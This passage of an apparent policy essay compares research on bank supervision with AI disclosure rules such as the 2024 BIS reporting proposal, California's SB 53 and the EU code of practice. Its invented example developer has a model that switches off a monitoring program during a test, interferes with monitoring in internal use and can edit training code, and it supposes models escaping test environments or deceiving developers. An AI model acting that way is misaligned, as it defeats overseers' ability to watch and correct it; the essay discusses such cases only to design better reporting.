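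*Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance* (Berger, Davies and Flannery, 2000) found that supervisors' assessments of large bank holding companies were generally worse than stock and bond market indicators at predicting changes in performance, except when the assessments were based on a recent on-site inspection. Supervisors and bond rating agencies also each had information that would have helped the other. So even at large companies that investors watched closely, examiners seem to have learned things that others hadn't, but the advantage didn't last long.

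### Whether examinations change what banks do

Agencies examine risky banks more often, so simply comparing banks by how often they are examined would make examinations look useless or even harmful. Researchers therefore look for banks that got more or less supervision for reasons unrelated to their risk.

Rezende and Wu found such a reason in the examination schedule. The law let healthy banks go 18 months between examinations if their assets were below a limit, but required an examination every 12 months if their assets were above it. For most of these banks, the limit rose from $250 million to $500 million in the mid-2000s, which helped the researchers separate the effect of the schedule from other effects of bank size. Being just above the limit shortened the gap between examinations by about 98 days.

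For 1994 to 2012, they estimate that examining a bank 100 days sooner raised its return on equity by 1.68 percentage points, from an average of about 12%. It also cut bad loans as a share of total loans by 0.64 percentage points, from an average of about 1%. That is a surprisingly large fall for an examination that came only about three months sooner. It probably isn't an accounting effect, because examiners tend to make banks report more bad loans. Three years later, the effect on profits had disappeared, but about two-thirds of the effect on bad loans remained.

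Emmons (2012), in *Discussion of "The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance"*, praised the method in an earlier draft but pointed out that it applies only to small US banks. He also wondered whether the researchers had fully ruled out that larger banks simply perform better. The study also can't show what would happen at a troubled bank, because it includes only banks healthy enough to qualify for the longer schedule.

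*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) studies what happened when supervision almost disappeared. In 1983, the regional office that supervised savings and loan associations, or thrifts, in Arkansas, Texas and three neighboring states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, mainly for better transport links. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 quit rather than move, and most of those who stayed were clerical staff or junior assistants. This left two field agents to cover almost 500 thrifts.

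Examinations, which a separate staff carried out, also fell sharply. In 1984, 43% of the district's examiners were trainees, compared with 22% across all districts, according to Kandrac and Schlusche's slides.

The rules stayed the same, but the thrifts raised their risky real estate investments by about 7 percentage points of assets relative to thrifts elsewhere, grew faster and used accounting tricks to inflate their reported capital. Similar commercial banks in the same area, which had different supervisors, showed no such pattern. The thrifts were also more likely to fail, and their failures cost the insurance fund more, partly because officials took longer to close insolvent ones. Washington sent in 250 staff from around the country in 1986, according to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*. Kandrac and Schlusche's 2017 draft reports that the additional risk-taking then stopped.

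This is strong evidence that having some supervision matters, but it doesn't show how much a bank already under normal supervision would gain from more. The timing was also unusually bad, since Congress had just allowed thrifts to make riskier kinds of loans.

Examiners at these thrifts checked the books for compliance with the rules but had no authority to judge what a loan was worth. Supervisors could judge both loans and managers, and could ask a board to correct problems. Nearly all the supervisors left at once, which suggests that judgment mattered a great deal. But examinations fell at the same time, so the study can't separate the effects of the two changes. The published version is titled *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021).

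*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) looked at larger companies. Each Federal Reserve district gives the most attention to its biggest banks, so a bank that ranks near the top of one district may get more attention than a similar bank in a district with bigger neighbors. According to Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog, the top five banks in a district get 15% to 50% more supervisory hours than similar banks ranked lower in their districts.

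These top-ranked banks had bad-loan ratios roughly 15% to 25% lower than their matches elsewhere. A 20% increase in supervisory hours was associated with a 9% to 10% fall in earnings volatility. Profits and growth were no lower, so the extra safety seems to have cost the banks little. But matching can account only for differences that researchers can measure, and the top bank in a district might be safer because it has loyal customers or weak competitors. Supervisory hours include meetings and report-reading as well as examinations, so the results don't show which of these helped.

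Two European studies more closely isolate the effect of the inspection itself. Passalacqua and co-authors used a partly random element in how the Bank of Italy chose banks to inspect. After an inspection, banks admitted to more bad loans, cut credit to weak firms and lent more to healthy ones. In Portugal, Bonfim and co-authors found that special inspections of banks' loan books roughly halved the chance that a bank would refinance a "zombie" firm, one too weak to survive without fresh credit. Both studies show a change in lending decisions as well as in the accounts. But Portugal ordered its inspections during a financial crisis, when there were many hidden problems to find, and routine visits to healthy banks might achieve much less.

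Supervisors may not need to visit to have this kind of effect. Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik studied the central bank of Brazil, which uses software to analyze supervisory data and then takes action at particular banks. Those banks revealed inconsistencies in their reported credit risk and tightened lending to weak borrowers. The follow-up seems to have mattered here, regardless of where the supervisor was.

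### Uneven standards, capture and paperwork

Banks with the same accounts don't always get the same rating. Agarwal and co-authors studied state-chartered banks that federal and state agencies examined in turn on a fixed schedule, so the same bank faced both under the same rules. The federal examiners were tougher and lowered ratings almost twice as often. As Rezende and Wu summarize the results, banks reported more bad loans and lower profits after a federal visit, largely because they were reporting more strictly. This is convincing evidence that the agencies differed, but it leaves open which was right.

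Supervisory standards also change over time. Krainer and Lopez (2009), in *Do Supervisory Rating Standards Change*, cite earlier research finding that examiners were tougher from 1989 to 1992 than from 1993 to 1998. Banks can also sometimes choose their supervisor. Hirtle and colleagues cite work by Rezende showing that banks that switched between state and national charters typically got a better rating from the new agency. This might be because agencies compete for banks' business, or because banks switch when they are already improving.

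Capture is harder to measure, because a good rating can result from either a healthy bank or a friendly examiner. The most worrying evidence comes from comparisons between countries. Rezende and Wu quote the economist Ross Levine's conclusion that giving supervisors more power led to more corruption in bank lending, except in countries with the best-developed political institutions. Countries differ in so many ways that these comparisons are weak evidence about any single agency.

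The New York Fed tries to prevent capture by rotating the members of its bank teams, who may stay for five years at most, barring special circumstances. Team leaders at the largest firms have stayed about 2.3 years on average. But this means a leader may move on soon after learning how a very complicated company works.

Bankers also complain that examiners dwell on process, such as whether a committee kept proper minutes or a policy is up to date. The complaint has some basis, because the Federal Reserve's approach makes the bank responsible for managing its risks and the supervisor responsible for checking that the bank has strong procedures for doing so. This inevitably produces findings about procedures. Some will matter a lot, such as a missing limit on developer loans, and others will mostly generate paperwork.

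The evidence is mixed on a related complaint, that strict supervision reduces lending. Rezende and Wu cite studies showing that banks under supervisory action or with poor ratings lend less. But Granja and Leuz, in *The Death of a Regulator*, found that small-business lending rose by roughly 10% on average after stricter agencies replaced the Office of Thrift Supervision. The increase came mostly from well-capitalized banks, especially ones that had changed how they were managed.

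These complaints have shaped recent US policy. *Supervising failing banks* (2026), a set of research slides, describes a push to reform and consolidate supervision. It lists opposing criticisms, that supervisors miss risks and delay closing failing banks, and that they restrict credit too much. In October 2025, the OCC and FDIC proposed limiting matters requiring attention mainly to practices that could materially harm a bank's finances and to violations of law. The following month, the Federal Reserve told its examiners, in published principles, to focus on material financial risks and spend less effort on procedures and documentation. It also planned to cut the staff of the Board's supervision division by about 30% by the end of 2026.

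Governor Michael Barr objected that changes like these would make it harder for examiners to act before a weakness turns into a loss. The agencies answer that examiners who write up fewer trivial matters will have more time for serious ones. Both could be true, depending on how well examiners can tell in advance which bad procedures will lead to losses. The Little Rock thrifts are a poor guide to a 30% cut, because they lost nearly all their supervisors, while most Federal Reserve examiners work for the regional Reserve Banks, not the Board. Rezende and Wu's estimates involve a smaller change in supervision, but they come from small, healthy banks, and the argument is largely about big ones.

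## The 2024 US proposal for quarterly reports from AI developers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs US export controls and surveys defense suppliers. Its September 2024 proposal for quarterly reports from AI developers had numerical thresholds and fixed due dates, like the Call Report. But BIS would have gotten most of its information from questions it sent after a company filed, which is closer to how an examiner works.

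The proposal carried out Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The order required the Commerce Department to collect information about "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began on January 26, 2024, with a mandatory survey of companies it had identified as developing or planning such models, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2024). The BIS press release *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) called this survey a pilot. The rule would have also reached companies BIS had not identified, by requiring them to come forward. Companies that had completed the survey would have had to report only changes.

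### Who would have filed, and when

A US company, or any other US person, would have had to notify BIS if it did either of these things or planned to within six months:

- conduct a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations
- acquire, develop or come into possession of a computing cluster that could theoretically perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second for AI training, with its machines linked at more than 300 gigabits a second

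A cluster that just met the second limit could perform 10²⁶ operations, the first limit, in about 12 days at full speed. The second limit would therefore have applied to companies able to do a reportable training run even before they started one, and to cloud providers that only rent out their machines.

BIS also specified how to count operations. Many chips perform a multiplication followed by an addition as a single step, but the rule counted it as two operations. Without that instruction, one developer could have reported half as many operations as another for the same run.

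The proposal defined "training" less precisely, as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including fine-tuning after the main run. A developer that used 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations in the main run and 0.4 × 10²⁶ in fine-tuning could not easily tell whether it had done one reportable run or two exempt ones.

The proposal would have required AI developers to email notices by April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15. Each notice would have covered the quarter just ended and plans for the six months after the due date.

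A company with nothing new to report would have had to tell BIS so for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing. For example, a company that last reported an activity in July 2025 would have sent its seventh "no change" notice in April 2027. This would have helped BIS distinguish a company that had stopped training large models from one that had forgotten to file.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the survey required by the rule would take them 5,000 hours a year in total.

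### The questions that followed

After receiving a notice of activity, BIS would have sent the company questions on at least four subjects:

- current and planned work on training or developing dual-use models, including physical and cybersecurity protections for the training process
- who owns and possesses the model weights, and how the company protects them
- results of red-team tests, in which testers try to find dangerous abilities and flaws, and any steps taken in response
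- other information about the models' safety and reliability, or about risks to national security

The company had 30 days to answer. If BIS considered the answer incomplete, the company had 14 days to resubmit it. If BIS wanted something clarified, the company had seven days to reply, with a possible extension.

The rule said that the questions "may not be limited to" these subjects, so BIS could have added others. It would probably have needed to add at least one, because the executive order required companies to report the location and power of computing clusters, and none of the four subjects mentions either. BIS could also have sent every developer the same questionnaire or written a different one for each.

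The proposal therefore combined a short fixed notice with follow-up questions at the agency's discretion. BIS could have asked about a new danger without amending the rule, although federal paperwork requirements would still have applied. But it would have had to rely on written answers, and the company, unlike a bank under examination, would have decided who answered and which records to consult.

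The Bureau of Industry and Security's existing survey rules provide some protection against evasive answers. Under its *Industrial Base Surveys*, a response is noncompliant if it gives only totals where the survey asked for specifics, and a typical survey has a company official certify that the answers are complete and correct. These measures make it riskier to lie or withhold information, but they don't help much when a company has sincerely misjudged its own model.

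### A filing by an invented developer

Suppose the rule had taken effect in early 2025. A developer called Ashby AI acquires a cluster of 150,000 chips in February, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, with links of 400 gigabits a second. The cluster's theoretical maximum is 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations a second, so it is reportable. Ashby also plans to train a model for 60 days from August 1. If the chips run at 40% of their theoretical speed, the run will use

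0.4 × 1.5 × 10²⁰ × 60 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations,

which is reportable too. Ashby lists both activities in its April notice. The table also shows what it might tell BIS in later replies, once the model exists.

| Subject | Ashby's answer | Could BIS compare it across firms? |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster (notice) | One above both limits, acquired in February | Yes |
| Training run (notice) | One above 10²⁶ operations, starting August 1 | Yes |
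| Training and its protection (reply) | 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations over 60 days, and two pages on network security | The figures, but not the two pages |
| Model weights (reply) | Owned by Ashby, stored at two sites, with 40 staff able to copy them | Yes, if BIS defines "able to copy" and asks every firm |
| Red-team tests (reply) | Completed 12 of 40 biological-weapons tasks before safeguards and 2 after | Only with firms that ran the same test |
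| Other safety information (reply) | Model switched off a monitoring program during a test | No |

The first two rows are the easiest to compare, but they reveal little about danger. The rule didn't even require exact figures for them, only that companies identify activities above the limits. Red-team results may not be comparable even when they are reported in the same format, because a rival that reports 2 of 40 may have used easier tasks or less skilled testers.

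The last answer is the most alarming, but BIS has no other answers to rank it against. It could still help BIS write a better questionnaire. The following quarter, BIS could ask every other developer whether a model had interfered with monitoring, and how many times, which would turn a discretionary question to one company into a standard question for all of them.

However, Ashby could release the model before BIS receives the test results. Training ends on September 29, and Ashby reports the completed run on October 15. If BIS sends its questions a week later, the reply with the test results is due on November 21.

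Suppose Ashby then spends a year using the model internally, without starting another large training run or acquiring another cluster. Under the text of the regulation, it would declare each quarter that it had no reportable activities, and BIS would send questions only if a company gave notice that it had some. BIS's explanation of the rule instead described the declaration as a statement that nothing in the last report had changed. That wording might have covered a new risk or a change in security. BIS would have needed to settle which version applied, because a model can still cause harm after its training ends.

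### An inspection power that BIS left unused

BIS based the proposal on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct industry to support national defense. Section 705, codified under the title *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, authorizes the President to require reports, inspect "books, records, and other writings, premises or property" and take sworn testimony. BIS's general survey rules repeat these powers, and its notice about the AI proposal quotes them, but the proposed regulation provided only for notices and written answers.

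So BIS already had a legal basis for some discretionary access but chose to ask for reports. It could have written a rule that let its staff visit Ashby to read the logs of the test in which the model switched off its monitor.

This power has limits. Officials must first define the scope and purpose of an inspection and make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data. The inspection must also serve the purposes of the Defense Production Act, which include studying whether US industry can support national defense. BIS therefore justified its proposal by arguing that military contractors would build these models into their products, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable, secure against attack and available. A visit to check a particular test result might fit that purpose, but a permanent team inside an AI company, like the New York Fed's teams at large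 banks, would be much harder to justify without a new law.

A person who willfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be negligible for a company that can afford 150,000 chips, but prison is a real threat to an executive. BIS can also seek a court order to enforce a subpoena.

### What commenters wanted changed

Industry groups mainly objected to the frequency and workload. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and internet companies, asked for reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer questions. It said BIS's estimate of 333 hours of work a year for each of 15 companies was far too low. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) also called for annual reports, noting that each one would involve computing, testing, business and legal teams.

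BIS's figure of 333 hours is the lowest possible average per company, not the maximum, as the Chamber read it, because it divides 5,000 hours by the largest possible number of companies. With five filers, the average would be 1,000 hours. Even so, 333 hours looks low. It is slightly less than a bank spends each year on the longest version of the Call Report, and an AI developer has no record of dangerous capabilities comparable to a bank's ledger.

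But companies could probably have afforded the cost easily. If each company needed ten times BIS's 333 hours, at an assumed $300 an hour, it would spend about $1 million a year. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), which supported quarterly reports, reasonably called compliance costs minimal compared with the cost of developing large models. The stronger objection is that the work would fall on a few technical experts whom the companies need for other work, including safety testing.

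Supporters and critics agreed that the requirements were unclear. The Center for AI Policy asked BIS to specify the information it would collect. CCIA and the Chamber asked whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported. CCIA also wanted BIS to develop a standard questionnaire in consultation with industry, and to consult again before revising it. This process would have made answers easier to prepare and compare, but it would have taken away some of BIS's freedom to ask new questions quickly.

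Other supporters thought the proposal too weak. Chaudhry (2024) wrote *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. He said developers should report unforeseen dangerous abilities within a week of discovery. He also asked for raw red-team data, including outliers, because an average can hide the one test in which a model gave useful help with a weapon. Finally, he asked for details of the testers' expertise and conflicts of interest, which would help BIS judge whether Ashby's 2 out of 40 was meaningful.

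*Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, raised the same concern about breakthroughs between quarterly reports. IAPS and Chaudhry both wanted a way for employees to report directly to BIS. This would partly replace an examiner's interviews, since an engineer who disagreed with the company's official answer could tell BIS. However, an examiner can also question employees who wouldn't come forward on their own.

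Some comments concerned secrecy. BIS promised to treat the reports as confidential, but CCIA and the Chamber wanted an explicit exemption from public-records requests. CCIA also considered email too insecure, which seems clearly right because the replies might describe how a company protects its model weights. The Center for AI Policy suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform. IAPS, by contrast, wanted BIS to share safety-critical information with other organizations under clear criteria.

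The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) argued that questions about who owns and possesses a model make little sense for open-source projects with many informal contributors. This is a fair concern about standard questions, but the problem may have affected few models above the threshold, because someone has to pay for a training run that large.

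### After Trump revoked the order

Comments closed on October 11, 2024, and the Biden administration did not finish the rule in the little more than three months it had left. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the instruction behind the proposal but did not automatically withdraw the proposal itself.

BIS does not appear to have published a final rule or a formal withdrawal. The proposal would have added a section 702.7 to BIS's survey regulations, but the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, lists only sections 702.1 to 702.6. The eCFR's *Definitions* page for those regulations was current to June 10, 2026. Companies therefore do not have to file the proposed quarterly notice.

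BIS's older survey powers did not depend on Biden's order, so the bureau could still send AI developers a mandatory questionnaire, as it did in January 2024, if it defined a purpose that fit the Defense Production Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that Congress extended the Act to September 30, 2026, and under section 705 the power to gather information continues for two years after the Act lapses.

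## Fixed fields and free text in AI disclosure rules

BIS would have written most of its questions after a developer had filed a notice. Current state and EU rules specify in advance the topics developers must cover, but mostly let them answer in their own words. The rules use fixed fields for facts such as a model's release date and size, and free text for descriptions of its dangers.

### What developers have to write

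The closest thing to a bank form is the Model Documentation Form in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. It has tick boxes for the kinds of input a model accepts and numerical fields for its parameters, training compute and the energy used in training. The rest is free text. Fifteen entries have a recommended length, from 20 words on the model's architecture to 400 on how the developer trained it, and the recommended lengths add up to about 3,000 words.

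The AI Office, the Commission unit that oversees these models, gets training compute to at least two significant figures, but national authorities get only the order of magnitude. A national authority therefore couldn't tell a training run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations from one of 2.9 × 10²⁶. Officials have to request the information, and may request only the items they strictly need at the time. A developer keeps the form up to date on its own premises and may never have to send it to the government.

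Even the numerical fields are less strictly defined than those on a Call Report. Where the Commission has not set a method for measuring energy or computing, each developer describes its own. The 2024 Commerce proposal was stricter, since it specified how to count a combined multiplication and addition.

The form has no entry for dangerous abilities or internal use. Those subjects belong in a separate safety and security model report, where a developer explains to the AI Office what risks it found and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. According to the European Commission, the code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The AI Act also requires a public summary of training data on an official template. The documentation form uses the template's definitions of data sources, such as web crawling and user data, so both documents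 should classify a dataset the same way.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. Seven of the report's items are basic facts, including the developer's website, the release date and the languages the model supports. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and any other steps they took under their safety framework. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes much the same list in SB 315. Both states let a developer put the information in a system card, a longer document about a model's tests and behavior.

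The July text of the FRONTIER Act, on Rep. Lori Trahan's website, also has eleven items. Six of its seven factual items match California's, and the other is a description of any substantial modification. The bill requires "summaries" in a machine-readable format, but its list never uses that word, so it is unclear which items the requirement covers. A machine-readable file makes it easy to extract every release date, but it does little to help extract information from a paragraph about biological weapons.

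The main safety document under the state laws is the frontier AI framework, which a large developer publishes on its website. SB 53 lists ten topics for it, such as how the developer sets risk thresholds, protects unreleased model weights and manages the risk that a model will get around oversight during internal use. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists many of the same topics for Illinois, and Davis Wright Tremaine considers the California, New York and Illinois laws substantially harmonized. The overlap saves a developer from writing three different frameworks, but it doesn't make different companies' frameworks comparable.

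California also requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law doesn't specify the summary's contents or length. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes a similar duty to report to that state's emergency management agency.

The OECD runs a voluntary questionnaire for companies that follow the Hiroshima code of conduct, which the G7 countries agreed on in 2023. Every company answers the same questions, mostly in prose, and the OECD publishes the answers.

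| Disclosure | Fixed fields | Free text | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Model Documentation Form | Dates, tick boxes, model size, computing, energy | Design, training process, choice of data | Authorities on request; part goes to companies that build on the model |
| EU training-data summary | Common categories of data source | Descriptions of the data | Public |
| Transparency reports (California, Illinois, FRONTIER Act) | Release date, languages, types of output | Intended uses, risk assessments and results | Public, with redactions |
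| Safety frameworks (California, New York, Illinois) | None | How the developer handles each listed topic | Public, with redactions |
| Internal-use summaries (California, Illinois, FRONTIER Act) | None | Whatever the developer includes | Government |
| EU safety and security model report | Few | Risks, tests, safeguards and reasons for going ahead | AI Office |
| OECD questionnaire | Few | Answers to common questions | Public |

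### One question in two formats

The difference between the formats is easiest to see with internal use, which outsiders can't observe. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced a lawsuit over related conduct, alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

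Ashby AI, the invented developer from the previous section, had a model that switched off a monitoring program during a test. Suppose its staff then use the model for three months and Ashby files this summary:

> Staff used the model for software engineering and research. In rare cases, it interfered with monitoring software while completing long tasks. We corrected the permissions involved and still assess the catastrophic risk from internal use as low.

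An official learns from the summary that the model interfered with monitoring, what it was doing at the time, and what Ashby changed afterward. A form written a year earlier might have had no field for any of this. But the word "rare" in the summary could mean two cases or two hundred. The summary also omits that the model can edit the code Ashby uses to train its successor, and an official has no way to notice the omission.

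Now suppose Ashby and a rival, Birch AI, answer fixed questions instead.

| Field | Ashby | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Used an unreleased frontier model internally | Yes | Yes |
| Model could change training code without a person's approval | Yes | No |
| Sessions in which reviewers found interference with monitoring | 6 | 2 |
| Share of sessions reviewed | 100% | 5% |

Ashby can no longer skip the question about training code. The last two rows also show why one field is often not enough. Birch reported two cases but reviewed only one session in twenty. If it chose those sessions at random, two cases suggest about 40 in total (2 / 0.05), though an estimate based on two cases is very uncertain. Without the last field, the official would not know how little Birch had checked and could conclude that its model behaved better than Ashby's.

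The fields still don't show what happened in those sessions. The count goes up by one whether a model crashed the monitor by filling up a disk or searched for the off switch and then deleted the record. Most safety engineers would find the second case far more worrying.

California's reports on critical safety incidents already combine fixed fields and free text. A report gives the date and states whether the incident was associated with internal use, then explains in prose what happened and why it qualifies. But even yes-or-no answers are hard to compare when laws define incidents differently. California's SB 53 counts a loss of control or a theft of model weights only if it results in death or bodily injury, whereas the July FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, counts both without that condition. If a model escaped a test environment and hurt nobody, the developer might have to report it under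 the federal bill but not in California, unless the incident met another part of California's definition, for example because the model deceived the developer to get around its monitoring.

### How comparable current disclosures are

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed numbers, scoring 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what counts as adequate disclosure and an example, so the index is a kind of standardized form. It measures how much companies disclose, so a company with a dangerous model could score well by being open about it.

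The average score was about 41 out of 100, or about 36 without IBM, which scored 95. xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

Companies published many test results, but often said too little about their methods for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on the questions may score high without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. Two companies could therefore report 80% on the same test without a reader being able to tell whether the scores were comparable.

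The average had been 58 in 2024, but that comparison needs care. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, the 2025 index was the first to change the original indicators. Companies also participated less. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted their own reports and six whose reports the researchers had to compile. The three lowest scorers were all in the second group. Still, some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

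The 2024 index provides better evidence for fixed questions. The 2023 index relied on whatever companies had already published. In 2024 the researchers asked each company to submit a report against the same 100 indicators, and companies made new information public on 16.6 of them on average. Several revealed for the first time how much computing they had used to train their main models. The average score rose from 37 to 58. Companies volunteered, so the results don't show how they would answer a compulsory form, but they do suggest that companies had left some information unpublished because nobody had asked them for it directly.

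Published safety frameworks are harder to score. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organization METR, finds that companies' policies share elements such as a testing schedule and an update process. But the policies all differ, some substantially. NVIDIA's and Cohere's, for example, emphasize risks in particular fields of use and don't focus solely on catastrophic risks. Two policies can therefore contain the same elements but address different risks.

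All of this evidence concerns disclosures companies made largely by choice. The 2025 index came out the month before SB 53 took effect, and the models it covered, such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3, are now well behind the frontier. Mandatory reports may be more consistent.

### The first summaries in California

The public knows almost nothing about the internal-use summaries that developers have sent to California. A large developer on the default three-month schedule should have filed about three by now, but the law lets developers set another reasonable schedule.

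The California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a confidential portal for the summaries but doesn't include a template, the number of filings or a list of filers. SB 53 exempts the summaries from public-records requests and limits access within the government to people who need the information. Incident reports are also confidential, and CalMatters (2025) describes the law's transparency measures as stopping short of full public visibility.

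Some of this secrecy is justified, because a summary might describe exactly how a model got past a company's monitoring. But it also prevents researchers from telling whether developers are filing careful, detailed summaries or a single reassuring paragraph. The National Law Review reports that the office will begin publishing anonymized annual summaries of critical safety incidents by January 1, 2027. Those will cover incidents, so the internal-use assessments will probably remain unpublished.

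The lack of a public template is odd given the legislature's stated reasons for the law. In its findings, the legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" because companies' voluntary reports were inconsistent. But the summary is mandatory without being standardized, and each developer writes the summary of its own assessment.

### The case for prose

The best argument for free text is that nobody yet knows how to measure the risks these laws are about. Banks and their supervisors can agree on what makes a loan 90 days past due, but there is no accepted unit for how likely a model is to escape its developer's control. If a form required a number, every company would supply one, and officials might rank companies by figures that each had calculated differently. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* moved away from numerical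 targets by leaving out key performance indicators and tightening the reporting commitments instead.

Regulators can estimate risk from facts reported on a form, without requiring developers to report the risk itself. The Call Report has no line for a bank's probability of failure, so supervisors estimated it from ordinary facts about loans and capital. An AI form could similarly include fields for how many days outside testers had with a model, or whether they tested it with its safeguards switched off. But bank supervisors could learn which facts mattered from hundreds of past failures. AI regulators don't have that record, so for now they would have to choose their fields mostly by judgment.

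Free text also suits changing technology better than fixed fields do. AEI argues that mandated transparency suits a technology that moves faster than prescriptive rules can. The EU form already shows how a fixed field can become outdated. National authorities and companies that build on a model see its size only as a range, and the highest range is "more than one trillion parameters", so models with 1.1 trillion and 10 trillion parameters would get the same tick.

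Lists of free-text topics also go out of date, though probably more slowly. SB 53's ten topics don't specifically include the use of AI to develop better AI. Just over a year after the governor signed the law, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommended requiring transparency about this use. Because the topic of internal use is broad, a developer could already have discussed the subject there, but it could also have left it out.

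### The case for fields

Free text invites boilerplate. A company can file the same careful sentences every quarter and change only the date, which tells officials nothing new. SB 53 may even encourage vagueness, because it requires a large developer to comply with its own published framework. A promise to stop training if a model passes a particular test is much easier for the Attorney General to enforce than a promise to take "appropriate measures."

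The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should deter outright lies. However, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. These are more useful when a company has made a specific claim. An engineer who knows of 60 cases of interference can easily contradict a report of six, but would struggle to disprove a report that calls such cases "rare".

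Fixed fields can also produce boilerplate, such as zeros and "N/A". The EU form accepts "N/A" for training energy if the developer lacks critical information from a supplier, but the developer must say what is missing. A zero for safety incidents might mean that none occurred or that the company didn't look for them. Asking how the company looked, as in the Ashby example, helps distinguish these cases but makes the form longer.

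Prose also lets a company choose what to emphasize. The company can write four pages on the biological-weapons tests its model passed and one line on a cybersecurity test that went badly. With fixed fields, both results take up the same space, and a blank is obvious. The 2024 transparency index supports this argument, since the same companies disclosed more when researchers gave them a common list. But a list can't reveal omissions on topics it doesn't cover.

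The choice between fixed fields and free text still matters when AI tools read the reports. Software can now pull facts out of thousands of pages of prose, but it can't extract a number that the company never wrote down. Wan and colleagues tried AI agents for this work and found them helpful, but still reviewed every piece of information by hand. Their index covered 13 companies and took the team a year. Agents have improved a lot since then and could probably do most of this work now.

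Both formats can appear in the same document, with a count followed by a paragraph explaining it. For reports on internal use, this seems clearly better than either one alone, because the count shows how often something happened and the paragraph shows how bad it was. Somebody other than the developer would have to define the count. Singer and colleagues' Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* treats the level of detail in safety frameworks as a choice California still has to make, and the governor's November recommendations would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. The July FRONTIER Act would direct the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for frameworks and allow it to prescribe formats for the other reports, so the department could add fields to the internal-use summary without Congress amending the law.

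## Size and compute thresholds that decide who reports

Bank regulators mostly use total assets to determine which firms must file reports, while AI laws use training compute, revenue or spending. The same tests often determine which firms face discretionary access. The largest banks have permanent teams of examiners, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act would give outside verifiers access to records only at the very largest AI developers.

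### Tailoring in banking

Bank regulators use "tailoring" to mean setting lighter rules for smaller or simpler banks. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set tougher standards for bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. A 2018 law, S. 2155, raised that threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide which standards should still apply to companies with between $100 billion and $250 billion.

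The Fed responded in 2019 by sorting companies with at least $100 billion in assets into four categories. The indicators it chose include assets, cross-border activity, and short-term wholesale funding, which is money from large investors who can withdraw it quickly (ABA Banking Journal, *Fed Finalizes Regulatory Tailoring Proposal for Large Firms*, 2019).

| Category | Companies covered (all with at least $100 billion in assets) |
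|---|---|
| I | The eight US banks that regulators consider systemically important worldwide |
| II | At least $700 billion in assets, or $75 billion in cross-border activity |
| III | At least $250 billion in assets, or $75 billion in nonbank assets, short-term wholesale funding or off-balance-sheet exposure |
| IV | The rest, which included Silicon Valley Bank's parent before the bank failed in 2023 |

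A company can move into a higher category on one measure alone. A company with $150 billion in assets and $80 billion in cross-border activity belongs in Category II, even though its assets are far below the $700 billion threshold.

The 2018 law also required regulators to shorten the Call Report for banks with less than $5 billion in assets, so they opened the short form, FFIEC 051, to most banks below that size.

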